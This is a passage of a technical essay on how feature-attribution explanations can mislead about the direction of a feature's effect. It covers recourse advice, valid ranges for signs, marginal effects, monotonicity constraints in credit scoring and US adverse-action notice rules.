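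One of the paper's positive examples shows why removing the exceptional points doesn't help. The model is exp(b‖x‖), where b is positive and ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. To double the output, a person has to move ln(2)/b further from the origin. The paper excludes the origin from the possible inputs, which makes the advice formally continuous, but with one feature, people at −0.01 and 0.01 still get opposite advice.

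Ignoring the single input where a continuous score fails is also risky. SmoothGrad's score for x² is useless only at exactly 0, but if a form records x to the nearest 0.1, everyone between −0.05 and 0.05 appears as 0 and gets no advice.

Fokkema and colleagues suggest changing the task so that an explanation could either give several successful directions instead of one or use more abstract features, such as the distance from normal. "Increase the distance" is stable advice for every applicant assessed by the φ(x²) classifier, including someone at 0, and lets them choose the direction.

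### Small steps and changed decisions

Local faithfulness concerns small changes, while recourse needs a change large enough to alter the decision, so the two can require scores with opposite signs. In the earlier classifier with log-odds x³ − 3x, a person at x = 0 has a probability of 0.5. The slope there is negative, so small decreases in x raise the probability.

If acceptance requires a probability of 0.8, this is good advice, since lowering x by about 0.51 is enough. But if acceptance requires 0.95, no decrease will work, because the probability peaks at about 0.88 when x is −1 and falls as x decreases further. The person has to raise x by about 2.1, even though this lowers the probability at first. With a reach of 2.5, a recourse-sensitive score at 0 has to be positive, but a locally faithful score can't be, so no attribution method can meet both requirements.

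A globally faithful sign doesn't have this problem. If a plus is valid over the feature's whole range, every decrease lowers the probability, so a person who changes only that feature can reverse the decision only by increasing it. The sign still doesn't show how large the increase must be or whether the person can achieve it.

In the United States, lenders have to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and they often pick the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested how often these features are responsive, meaning that some feasible change to the feature alone would lead to approval. They listed up to four features for each rejected applicant in three public lending datasets.

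For a logistic regression model trained on one of the datasets, 41.0% of rejected applicants could get approval by changing one feature, 36.8% had to change at least two, and 22.2% couldn't get approval. Only 22.7% of the SHAP explanations and 7.3% of the LIME explanations included a responsive feature, meaning one that could get the applicant approved if changed alone. SHAP therefore included such a feature for about 55% of the applicants whom a single change could help, and LIME for about 18%. Logistic regression is monotone, so changes of direction can't explain these failures. The methods don't account for which features people can change or how much change the decision requires.

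Cheon and colleagues did find changes of direction in a tree-based model trained on another dataset. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them only if they reduced this to below 50.4% or to between 65.1% and 67.7%. Cutting it to 66% would therefore work, but cutting it further to 55% would not. Advice to lower it points in the right direction and satisfies recourse sensitivity, but a person who follows it can still be rejected. For another applicant, who earned 4,100 dollars a month, the only change in income that would lead to approval was earning at least 581 dollars less. Fewer than 7% of the explanations for this model included a feature that was responsive, led to approval at every value past some threshold, and had to change in the direction most people would expect.

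### Advice that stops working

Advice can also fail because the model changes after the person receives it. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for changes that would succeed under many models that fit the data almost equally well, so that the advice is more likely to still work after retraining. Stability across models is separate from continuity in the input, because a recommendation can work under every plausible model and still be the opposite of what a nearly identical applicant gets.

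The advice can even cause the change. According to *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), if many applicants follow their recommendations, the data shift, and a model refitted to the new data may reject the same people when they reapply. The paper proves this can happen when the recommended actions alter, or depend on, features that don't cause the outcome. For example, if applicants learned to change something that merely accompanies reliable repayment, it would stop predicting repayment. The paper advises lenders and other decision-makers to recommend changes to the causes of the outcome instead of relying on standard counterfactual explanations.

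## Explanations that report more than one score

For the anomaly detector φ(x²), a negative score at x = −0.5 is correct for changes of up to 1, while a negative score at x = −0.01 is correct only for changes of up to 0.02. The score alone doesn't show this difference, but an explanation could add the range over which the score is valid. Other formats report the effect of a particular change, the whole curve, or several directions at once.

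### A sign with its valid range

Reporting the valid range takes only one or two more numbers per feature. Two are better because a sign often holds further in one direction than in the other. At −0.5, for example, the minus sign is correct for every lower value, but only for higher values below 0.5.

The simplest way to find the range is to run the classifier with the feature set to many values and the others fixed, and note where the sign first gives the wrong comparison. This works for any classifier, but it can miss a failure between two tested values, because a trained model's output can rise and fall within a very narrow range. One applicant in the lending study by Cheon and colleagues would have been approved with credit use between 65.1% and 67.7%, and a check at every multiple of 5% would have missed this.

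Bilodeau and colleagues show how many evaluations are enough if the model's slope can't exceed some limit L. Their task is to distinguish a feature with no effect within a distance δ of the input from one that changes the output by at least ε somewhere in that range. With n random evaluations, they never mistake a feature without effect for one that has an effect, and they detect a real effect with probability

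1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, five random evaluations detect the effect 92% of the time, because an output that changes by ε at one value must also change at least a little at every value within ε/L on either side. The formula overestimates this rate if the change is largest at the end of the range, where there is only one side. Five random evaluations then detect the effect only 67% of the time. Three evenly spaced evaluations, one in the middle of each third of the range, always detect it.

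Brute force takes few evaluations for a single feature and a single person, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. A grid with three values per feature has 59,049 points and guarantees detection, provided that L limits the effect of changing all the features at once by the same amount.

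Without a limit on the slope, random checks can still show that wrong signs are rare. In *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, Alif and Afrin (2026) test the sign of the derivative at random points across the allowed ranges of all features. If none of 2,000 points has the wrong sign, they can be 95% confident that the sign is wrong on at most 0.15% of the domain. The same calculation works for one person's curve if the values of the one feature being varied are drawn at random from a range chosen beforehand. But the person might want to move to a value in the remaining 0.15%.

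Alif and Afrin also warn against comparing random pairs of cases, since these differ in every feature. For example, the output x₁ + b·x₂ always rises with x₁ when x₂ is fixed. But if the features are independent and b is large, the case with the higher x₁ has the lower output in almost half of all random pairs.

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, search for the largest box around the input in which an explanation remains good. They query the model at points inside a box, then try a larger box if every point passes or a smaller one if any point fails. A point passes if the explanation accurately predicts the model's output there, but the search also works with other tests, so a check of the sign could replace this one. If 1% of a box fails the test, there is about a 0.7% chance that 500 random queries all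 miss the failing part. The box allows every feature to change by the same amount, so the features need comparable scales.

### Proving that a sign holds

A limit on the slope can't prove which way the probability moves, because the probability stays close to its starting value near the input and could always dip slightly before the first query. A limit on the curvature solves this. If the slope at the input is g and the second derivative never exceeds K in absolute value, a change of h alters the probability by gh, with an error of at most Kh²/2. The sign of g therefore gives the correct direction for all changes smaller than 2|g|/K.

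The guaranteed range never exceeds the true range, but it can be much shorter. For φ(x²), K is 0.5. At −0.5 the slope is −0.246, which guarantees the minus sign for changes of up to 0.98, close to the true limit of 1. At 3, the same calculation guarantees the plus sign only for changes of up to 0.003, although the sign holds for changes of up to 6.

Another option is to prove that the derivative keeps the same sign throughout an interval. At −0.5, this can guarantee a negative sign only for changes of up to 0.5, because the curve changes direction at 0. But it gives the right comparison between any two values in the interval, not just between the input and another value.

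*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) computes such bounds for ReLU networks. It first bounds the input to each unit within the region. A unit whose input is always positive passes the derivative on unchanged, and one whose input is always negative sets it to zero. If the input could have either sign, the method tracks the highest and lowest derivatives that could result. It works backwards through the layers to get bounds for each feature, and the direction is certain if both bounds have the same sign. The paper applies this to a model that predicts high incomes, and counts how many people have a provable direction for features such as age and education.

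The bounds become loose as networks grow. For one region of a network with 32 units in each hidden layer, an exact method found the steepest slope in 16 seconds. Computing the bounds took 7 seconds, and they were about 1% too high. With 64 units per layer, the exact method didn't finish in 1,000 seconds. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the average bound was 688, but considering more cases separately reduced it to 397, so the first was at least 73% too high. Loose bounds on a derivative often lie on both sides of zero, so they don't determine its sign.

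There may be no computationally easy way around this. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), checking whether a trained network is monotone is as hard as certifying that small changes to an input can't alter the decision. For networks with smooth, S-shaped units, checking monotonicity is at least as hard as deciding whether polynomial conditions hold for all real numbers. In their experiments, Alif and Afrin could certify only the networks built to be monotone.

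### The effect of a stated step

A valid range doesn't show how much the probability changes. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend reporting the exact change for a stated step h, which they call the *forward marginal effect*:

C(x₋ᵢ, xᵢ + h) − C(x).

It takes two evaluations of the model and needs neither a baseline nor a fitted line. The sign now belongs to a particular step, so two steps from the same input can have opposite signs without contradiction. From −0.5, φ(x²) gives:

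| Step | Change in probability | Slope at −0.5 times the step | Non-linearity measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.047 | −0.062 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.246 | −5.0 |
| 1.5 | +0.169 | −0.369 | −1.1 |

Scholbeck and colleagues want to abandon derivatives for this purpose because people tend to multiply them by a step of one unit or more. The third column shows how wrong the result can be. They also note that a large enough step crosses the jumps of a decision tree, which the derivative misses. Abandoning derivatives seems right when someone has a particular change in mind. If they only want to know which way a small change would move the probability, the derivative is still better, because a step of 1 from −0.5 would wrongly suggest that the feature doesn't matter.

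The step should therefore fit the question and the feature's units, such as one kilogram for body weight. One standard deviation of the feature is another common choice. A large step can move a point outside the range of the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on values of x between −5 and 5, with an outcome of x² plus noise. For a step of 1, the effects became irregular once x was above 4, and they recommend not interpreting such effects.

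The effect of a step also doesn't show what happens along the way. To measure this, Scholbeck and colleagues compare the curve with the secant, the straight line between its two ends. Let g(t) be the probability after a fraction t of the step, and ḡ its average along the step. Their *non-linearity measure* is

1 − ∫₀¹ [g(t) − g(0) − t(g(1) − g(0))]² dt / ∫₀¹ [g(t) − ḡ]² dt.

A value of 1 means the curve is a straight line, so half the step has half the effect. A value of 0 or below means a flat line at the curve's average height fits it at least as well as the secant. In the table, only the step of 0.25 is close to linear.

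The measure is a useful warning, but it doesn't detect changes of direction. The function v⁵ rises throughout the interval from v = 0 to v = 1 but scores about −1.2, almost the same as the step of 1.5 in the table, which crosses a turning point. The rippled line x + 0.05 sin(100x) scores about 0.98 between 0 and 1, although it decreases on 44% of that interval.

Scholbeck and colleagues also suggest searching for the largest step that is still roughly linear, for example with a score of at least 0.9. For increases from −0.5, that step is about 0.34, or about a third of the valid range. This shorter limit is useful if the person wants to know how much a smaller step would achieve, but it's too strict if they only care about the direction.

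A step can also change several features at once, a case Definition 1 doesn't cover. For example, raising either feature of φ(x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂) alone from 0 to 1 increases the probability, but raising both together lowers it. The reader has to ask for the joint step to learn this.

### The whole curve

Goldstein and colleagues' plots draw one curve per case, called an *individual conditional expectation* curve, so the user doesn't have to choose a step. The forward marginal effect is the vertical distance between two points on this curve. For the anomaly detector, the curve shows the turn at 0, the valid range from any input and the size of every effect.

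This takes more computation and much more of the reader's attention. With 30 features and 50 values each, one person's explanation requires 1,500 evaluations and contains 30 plots. Each plot still varies only one feature, so the plots can't show what happens when two features change together.

Parts of a curve may also describe cases that can't exist. For an applicant with 25 years of work experience, the curve for age includes the prediction at age 20. On the plot, that prediction looks no different from those at realistic ages.

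Averaging the curves of many cases gives a *partial dependence* plot. It is easier to read than hundreds of separate lines, but rising and falling curves can cancel out, as they did in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues. Drawing the individual curves behind the average reveals this cancellation.

### What averaging loses

Averaging single numbers has the same problem. Suppose the inputs to φ(x²) are spread evenly between −1 and 0.9, and each increases by 0.1. The average effect is zero because the decreases on the left cancel the increases on the right. For this reason, Scholbeck and colleagues argue against summarising a nonlinear model by one average effect, although the practice is common in statistics.

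SHAP scores are even less suited to averaging. Because of completeness, the features' average scores add up to zero if the background data are the same cases that the scores are averaged over. In an additive model, every feature's average score is then zero, however strong its effect. Averaging the absolute values instead ranks the features but removes the signs.

Averaging absolute SHAP scores removes the direction of each feature's effect, and Kim and colleagues try to restore it with a φ-table. They pick the features with the highest average absolute SHAP scores, fit a linear model to the predictions using only those features, and report each coefficient with a confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the feature is important but has no clear direction. In a simulation with known effects, the table's sign was always correct for features with a truly linear effect, but the table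 also gave a direction to about 7% of the features that had none.

They also applied the table to random forests trained on seven real datasets. The share of selected features without a clear direction was 36% for bike rentals, 19% for air quality and 12% for California house prices. It was zero for aircraft wing noise and power plant output.

A clear direction in this table is a much weaker claim than a sign that holds globally. If the output is x² and the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 2, the best-fitting line slopes upward. With enough data, the confidence interval for the slope will exclude zero, even though the output falls as x rises for a third of the cases. The quality of the fit also matters. In the wing-noise result, all the selected features had a clear direction, but the linear model explained only about 64% of the variation in the forest's predictions. Kim and colleagues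 also report this figure in the table, and readers should consider it alongside the directions.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* measures how much information about the direction of a feature's effect is lost when scores are averaged. It uses SHAP to explain two film-review classifiers whose inputs are internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small. To find each feature's actual effect, it sets the feature to zero and measures how much the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changes. It then compares the effects in each sentence with the SHAP scores for that sentence and with scores averaged over many sentences.

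For a linear classifier, the correlation between score and signed effect among the features active in a sentence was 0.14 using the sentence's own scores and −0.31 using the averages. For a small neural network, it was 0.09 and −0.44. The sentence's own scores did better in 88% of sentences for the linear classifier and 92% for the network. They still predicted the direction of an effect only weakly, so the result is mostly evidence against the averages.

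In the linear classifier, a feature's averaged SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average activity in the explained sentences and in the background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. This explains the lost direction, but not clearly negative correlations.

### Effects by region

An average effect is more useful when the cases it covers have similar effects. Scholbeck and colleagues compute the forward marginal effect for every case, then use a decision tree to divide the cases into regions where the effects differ as little as possible. The average within a region is its *conditional average marginal effect*.

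Splitting the earlier example at x = 0 gives:

| Inputs | Average effect of a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| All, from −1 to 0.9 | 0 |
| Below 0 | −0.021 |
| Above 0 | +0.023 |

Two numbers and a boundary now describe a pattern that the overall average didn't show at all. But the description is wrong for people between −0.05 and 0. Although they are in the region with the negative average, a step of 0.1 takes them past the turning point and raises their probability.

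The regions also depend on the step size. For a step of 1, the average effect among inputs from −1 to 0 is zero because the probability falls for inputs below −0.5 and rises for those above it. The regions should therefore be split at −0.5 instead. Reusing regions from a small step for a larger one can bring back the cancellation that the regions were supposed to remove.

On the Boston housing data, Scholbeck and colleagues estimated the effect of adding one room to the average home in a census tract. The overall average effect was about $5,430, with a standard deviation equal to 68% of that average. In one region with 113 tracts, the average effect was about $6,790, with a standard deviation equal to 31% of that average. The average non-linearity score in that region was 0.93, so adding half a room would have had about half the effect.

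Regions work well when another feature determines the direction of an effect. In the study by Goldstein and colleagues, for example, a split on the number of rooms would separate most of the tracts where predicted prices rise with the age of homes from those where they fall. But small changes in the data can move the boundaries of the tree that defines the regions. Scholbeck and colleagues use a tree method that splits only if a statistical test supports the split. Someone near a boundary should still check the effect for their own case, which takes only two evaluations of the model.

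### Several directions and pairs of features

At x = 0, moving either way raises the probability of φ(x²). A single score can't express this, but a list of directions can. The list also distinguishes φ(x²) from φ(x³), which both have a gradient score of zero at this point. Increasing or decreasing x raises the probability for φ(x²), but only increasing x does so for φ(x³).

Fokkema and colleagues suggest such lists as a way around their result that useful advice sometimes has to change suddenly. In their example with x² and a reach of 2, people between −0.75 and 0.75 would get both "lower" and "raise", and everyone else would get one of the two. An option still appears or disappears suddenly at −0.75 and 0.75, but neighbours on either side of these points always share one option, so they never get opposite advice.

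A list of options without distances can mislead people about the effort involved, since one option may require far more change than another. With several features, there may be infinitely many successful directions. An explanation can then include only a few, and the person doesn't see the rest.

Second derivatives add information about how the slope changes and how features interact. Potyka and colleagues mention them as a more accurate but less concise alternative to gradient scores. If gᵢ are the slopes and Hᵢⱼ the second derivatives, changing the features by h₁, …, hₖ changes the probability by approximately

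Σᵢ hᵢgᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢhⱼHᵢⱼ.

For φ(x²) at −0.5, the slope is −0.246 and the second derivative is 0.462. These two scores give estimates of 0.53 for the distance from the input up to the turning point and 1.07 for the distance to the end of the valid range. The true distances are 0.5 and 1. For φ(x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂) at (0, 0), both slopes are 0.25 and the score for the pair is −0.75. Raising both features by h therefore changes the probability by about 0.5h − 0.75h². This estimate returns to zero at h = 2/3, which is also where the true probability returns to its starting value.

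With 30 features, there are 465 second derivatives in addition to the 30 slopes, too many for most readers. The approximation becomes inaccurate at larger distances. For a step of 3 from −0.5, it predicts that the probability of φ(x²) will rise by 1.34, which is impossible. For ReLU networks, the second derivatives of the log-odds are zero almost everywhere, because the log-odds are linear within each region. All pairs therefore get a score of zero, even if the features interact strongly across the kinks.

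### Can readers use the extra information?

There is little evidence, and some of it is discouraging. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, people did better with a plot of two features than with a chart of feature importance when judging statements that the explanation settled. But the plot hardly helped them notice what it did not settle.

The study by Jalali and colleagues is more encouraging, because the ranges in LIME's charts helped its participants. A sign wasn't guaranteed to be valid within the range, but people could evidently use an interval.

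Neither study tested signs with valid ranges, forward marginal effects or lists of directions. Forward marginal effects seem the most promising for people without training, because they can choose the step. The effect of a stated increase would have directly answered the question Xuan and colleagues asked their interviewees. People might still assume that twice the increase has twice the effect, but for φ(x²) at −0.5, doubling a step of 0.75 reverses the direction of the effect.

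## Classifiers built to be monotone

Developers can make the classifier monotone, so that one sign per feature is enough for every case, instead of adding detail to the explanation. Most classifiers constrained this way can still have flat stretches, so a plus sign means that increasing the feature never lowers the output, though it may not raise it.

### How to impose a direction

The most direct method restricts the signs of a neural network's weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function such as ReLU. If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, raising a feature can't lower any unit's output in the first layer, and therefore can't lower any in later layers, including the network's final output. To keep a weight positive during training, the software stores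 an unrestricted number θ and uses log(1 + exp(θ)) as the weight. If the output should fall as a feature rises, the developer reverses the feature's sign before it enters the network.

This guarantees the direction everywhere, but it can limit the shape of the curve. ReLU bends only upwards, and so does any sum of ReLU units with positive weights. In such a network, each extra missed payment would add at least as much to the log-odds of default as the one before. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) avoids this with an S-shaped activation function.

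A second method leaves the weights free and penalises slopes with the wrong sign. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, describe a version that minimises

prediction error + λ · the average over random inputs of Σᵢ max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)².

Here f is the model's output, and the sum covers the features that should raise it. A slope in the right direction adds nothing to the penalty. Training then goes as follows:

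1. Train the network with λ = 0.
2. Search the whole domain for the lowest slope in any constrained feature. An exact optimisation method can prove that no lower slope exists.
3. If the lowest slope is negative, increase λ and train again. Otherwise stop.

The penalty alone encourages monotone behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. Each training step checks 1,024 random inputs, which can all miss a small region where the slope has the wrong sign. In experiments on synthetic data in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026), networks trained with a penalty still went against the expected direction, while networks with restricted weights never did. The search in step 2 does give a guarantee, but only for the network it examined, so every retrained network needs a new search, and these searches become very slow for large networks.

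Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, needs a different method. According to *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025), the popular XGBoost and LightGBM libraries restrict which splits a tree may make and bound the values of its leaves. Suppose predicted risk must never fall as debt rises. The software may split applicants at a debt of 20 if the low-debt branch gets a value of 0.1 and the high-debt branch 0.3, but not if those values are reversed. This rule alone isn't enough, because later splits on income could raise one low-debt leaf to 0.35 and lower a high-debt leaf to 0.15. Some applicants could then reduce their predicted risk by borrowing more. The software therefore keeps every later low-debt leaf at or below 0.2, the midpoint of the two branch values, and every later high-debt leaf at or above it.

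If every tree is monotone in the required direction, so is their sum, and the guarantee holds at every input. But the gradient is zero at almost every input, as with any tree model.

Additive networks are easier to constrain because each feature has its own curve that can be checked separately. Chen and Ye compute the penalty at evenly spaced points on each curve and increase λ until the penalty vanishes, without searching the whole domain. They say that the direction then holds strictly, but a curve could dip between two of the points. If neighbouring points are d apart and the second derivative never exceeds K in size, a slope of at least Kd/2 at every point rules this out. K is easy to bound because their networks use only two smooth units per feature. This condition could still fail where a curve is almost flat, as one of theirs is.

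### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States have a practical reason to want each input to move a classifier's output in a predictable direction. Since the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they have had to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. The legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives examples of reasons, such as a recent change of job or overstretched finances.

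Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the "principal reasons". If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons may refer only to factors the system scored, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* adds that the lender can't leave out a principal reason. The law firm Skadden (2024) notes that, according to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

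These duties still apply, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn much of its guidance on consumer finance, nearly 70 documents in all (CFPB, 2025). The withdrawn documents include *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022), which dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms. Some states are adding duties. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan.

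Tan treats monotonicity in every input as a requirement of regulated credit scoring in one paper, but this seems too strong, and Tan acknowledges in the paper on synthetic data that regulators don't require it. A better argument for monotonicity is that applicants act on the reasons they are given. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB described refusal notices as a way for people to learn how to improve their credit status. An applicant who reads "too many recent credit inquiries" will try to have fewer. If the model's predicted risk falls again above some number of inquiries, having slightly fewer could raise it.

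Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo argue in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) that whenever lenders expect the risk of default to rise or fall with some measure of creditworthiness, the model has to behave that way. Otherwise, they say, it can't provide reasonable explanations for refusals.

Their case study uses simulated data on 50,000 credit-card customers, with ten predictors of default. Experts expected a single direction for six of them: the age of the applicant's oldest credit product, three measures of overdue debt and two counts of credit inquiries. The other four, which measure balances and the use of credit limits, stayed free. Nair and colleagues trained one network with the six constraints, using the penalty method, and one without. They compared AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter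 a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter:

| Network | AUC on training data | AUC on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.810 | 0.787 |
| Six predictors constrained | 0.807 | 0.797 |

The constrained network fitted the training data slightly less well but did better on new cases, as one would expect if the constraints kept it from learning noise. However, the comparison used a single split of the data, with 5,000 test cases, and the two networks also had different layer sizes and learning rates. It shows that constraints can be added with little loss of accuracy, but it is weak evidence that they improve accuracy.

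To explain a refusal, they chose a reference applicant with a 1.6% risk of default and used Baseline Shapley to divide the difference in log-odds between the two applicants among the features. For an applicant with a 29.4% risk, a short credit history accounted for 59.5% of the difference and credit inquiries in the past year for 31.2%. Both scores have the expected sign, as they must for constrained features.

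Nair and colleagues also want the probability to change continuously, which rules out boosted trees. Their reason is that two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a step and get quite different probabilities. This is a fair complaint about the probability but less so about the decision, since any model with an approval threshold accepts some applicants and rejects others who are almost identical.

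### What constraints cost

Koklev measured how adding monotonicity constraints affects the performance of boosted trees on five public datasets, using three software libraries. The table shows the average change. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a higher score is worse.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
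|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Koklev concludes that constraints reduce performance by almost nothing on large datasets and by the most on smaller ones with many constrained features. Five datasets are too few to separate the effect of dataset size from that of the number of constrained features. The smallest dataset had a low average performance loss, but it also had few constraints, and its result is very uncertain because it had only 300 test cases.

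The percentages also make the losses look a little smaller than they are. The largest loss for any library was 2.9%, on the Polish data. That loss would lower an AUC of 0.90 to 0.874. Since random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the drop is about 6.5% of the model's advantage over guessing.

Additive networks did better on two of the same datasets. On the Taiwan data, Chen and Ye report an AUC of 79.2% with constraints on six features and 78.9% without them, compared with 73.6% for logistic regression. On Give Me Some Credit, the networks reached 80.0% both with and without constraints.

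In the Taiwan data, the default rate rises with the length of the latest payment delay up to three months, then drops at four. The unconstrained additive network learned curves that fall for long delays, so it would rate some very late payers as safer than those with shorter delays. Chen and Ye suspect that debt collectors recover money from the worst cases, or that lenders have already screened out many such customers. The dataset lacks the information to test either explanation. Their monotonicity constraint removed the decline, but the curve for the latest month is almost flat beyond a delay of two months, so longer delays add little to the predicted risk.

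Tan's October 2026 paper measures how accuracy changes as the monotonicity constraints get stricter, using data on 458,913 American Express customers. The accuracy score combines how well the model ranks customers with the share of defaulters it places among the riskiest 4%. With 188 unconstrained features, the model scored 0.783. Keeping only the 87 features with a clear direction and constraining all of them lowered the score by about 0.014. Replacing the features with 15 constrained summaries lowered it by about 0.090. Much of this loss may come from discarding information rather than from the constraints.

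The unconstrained model's prediction moved against the expected direction in 9.1% to 15.2% of the tests that raised a feature, while the constrained models' predictions never did. The expected directions came from trends in the data used to develop the model, so some of these reversals may be real changes of direction rather than mistakes.

Tan also cites a loss of less than 0.0017 AUC from the companion study on synthetic data. That study generated its outcomes from monotone rules, so the constraint could never conflict with the true relation. The figure is a useful check on the training method, but it can't show how much the constraint reduces AUC when the true relation changes direction.

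### Proving which features were enough

Full monotonicity also makes a different kind of explanation easy to compute. This explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take, rather than a score for each feature. The set is minimal if dropping any feature would lose the guarantee.

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, find such a set in a few steps. They assume that raising a feature never lowers the outcome and that each feature has a known minimum and maximum.

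1. Make two copies of the input, a low one and a high one.
2. Pick a feature, set it to its lowest value in the low copy and its highest value in the high copy, and run the classifier on both.
3. If both copies get the same outcome, leave the feature free. If not, restore its original value in both and add it to the explanation.
4. Go on to the next feature, keeping the changes made so far.

In their example, a student's mark in a course is the higher of two numbers: the mark for an optional project, or 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework. A mark of at least 9 earns an A. One student has 10 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 for homework and no project, which gives 9.5. With a quiz mark of 0, the total drops to 6.5 and the grade to C, so the quiz stays in the explanation. The exam stays too, because without it the total would be 3.5. Homework drops out because setting it to 0 still leaves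 9, and the project drops out because no project mark can lower the grade. The quiz and exam marks therefore guarantee the A.

The method works because every possible input with the chosen features fixed lies between the two copies. Since both copies get the same outcome, a monotone classifier must give that outcome to every input between them. This takes only two runs of the classifier per feature. Without monotonicity, ten free features with ten possible values each could require checking ten billion combinations.

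There may be several minimal sets, and the order in which the method considers the features determines which one it finds. It doesn't necessarily find the smallest. Listing them all takes exponential time in the worst case, although Marques-Silva and colleagues found it fast in practice.

The same logic helps with recourse. To find out whether changing one feature could reverse a refusal, a lender needs to run a monotone classifier only once, with that feature set to the most favourable value the applicant can reach. If the result is still a refusal, no other reachable value of that feature will reverse it.

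Both shortcuts fail if the classifier's output can both rise and fall as a feature increases. The medical trial, for example, accepts patients with a blood pressure between 110 and 140, and it rejected a patient at 100. The lowest and highest possible pressures also lead to rejection, so the method would leave blood pressure free to vary and wrongly treat it as irrelevant.

The network of Nair and colleagues doesn't qualify either, because four of its predictors are free. One could fix those four at the applicant's values and apply the method to the other six. The resulting set would still guarantee the decision, but it would always include all four free predictors, even if some weren't needed.

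For images, nobody can say in advance whether a brighter pixel should make a ladybug more likely. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, also show that revealing more of an image can change the classification. In their example, a network classified a small set of pixels as a ladybug, the same set with a few more pixels from the picture as a newt, and the whole picture as a ladybug again. Their method doesn't need a monotone classifier, but it only approximates the minimal sets.

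### When the true relation turns

A monotonicity constraint prevents a feature's effect on the prediction from changing sign, even when its effect on the true outcome does. Suppose the true risk is x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model's prediction must never fall as x rises. The constrained prediction with the smallest mean squared error is 0.25 for every x up to 0.5, and x² after that. Someone at −1, who has the highest possible risk, gets the same prediction as someone at 0, who has none. A plus sign for x would describe this model accurately but badly mislead a doctor about the patient's risk.

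Developers should therefore constrain only features whose direction of effect is well supported, as both Koklev and Nair et al. do. This usually means leaving blood pressure and body mass index unconstrained.

But features that aren't constrained to be monotone can still change the direction of their effect. In the case study by Nair and colleagues, two rejected applicants had a larger share of heavily used credit cards than the reference applicant. This slightly raised the first applicant's predicted risk (+0.012 on the log-odds of default) and slightly lowered the second's (−0.024). If the network were monotone in this predictor, the two scores couldn't have opposite signs. The second applicant also had far more total debt than the reference applicant, and this lowered the predicted risk too.

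Even if a model is constrained to be monotone in every feature, it may not be monotone in the data used to compute those features. Tan's models use summaries of monthly records, including how much a customer's figures vary. Raising balances of 0 and 10 to 10 and 10 removes the variation, while raising them to 0 and 20 doubles it. Because a higher balance can raise or lower this feature, no sign constraint on it makes the model monotone in the balances. Tan left 15 such features unconstrained, which improved accuracy by about 0.01 on randomly chosen customers.

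### Direction without size

A refusal notice has to give the principal reasons, so the lender must also know which features mattered most. Monotonicity doesn't determine that ranking. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes an applicant whose leading reason changes with the comparison group, even though the model stays the same. When the group consists of accepted applicants with payment histories more similar to the applicant's, revolving credit use becomes the largest contribution.

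Even when every effect has the right direction, the sizes of the effects can also create bad incentives. In the Give Me Some Credit data, the free additive network of Chen and Ye learned rising curves for all three counts of late payments, but it gave payments 30 to 59 days late more weight than those 60 to 89 days late. Someone already a month behind could improve their score by waiting another month. To prevent this, Chen and Ye add a second penalty that requires the more serious feature to have the steeper curve at equal values.

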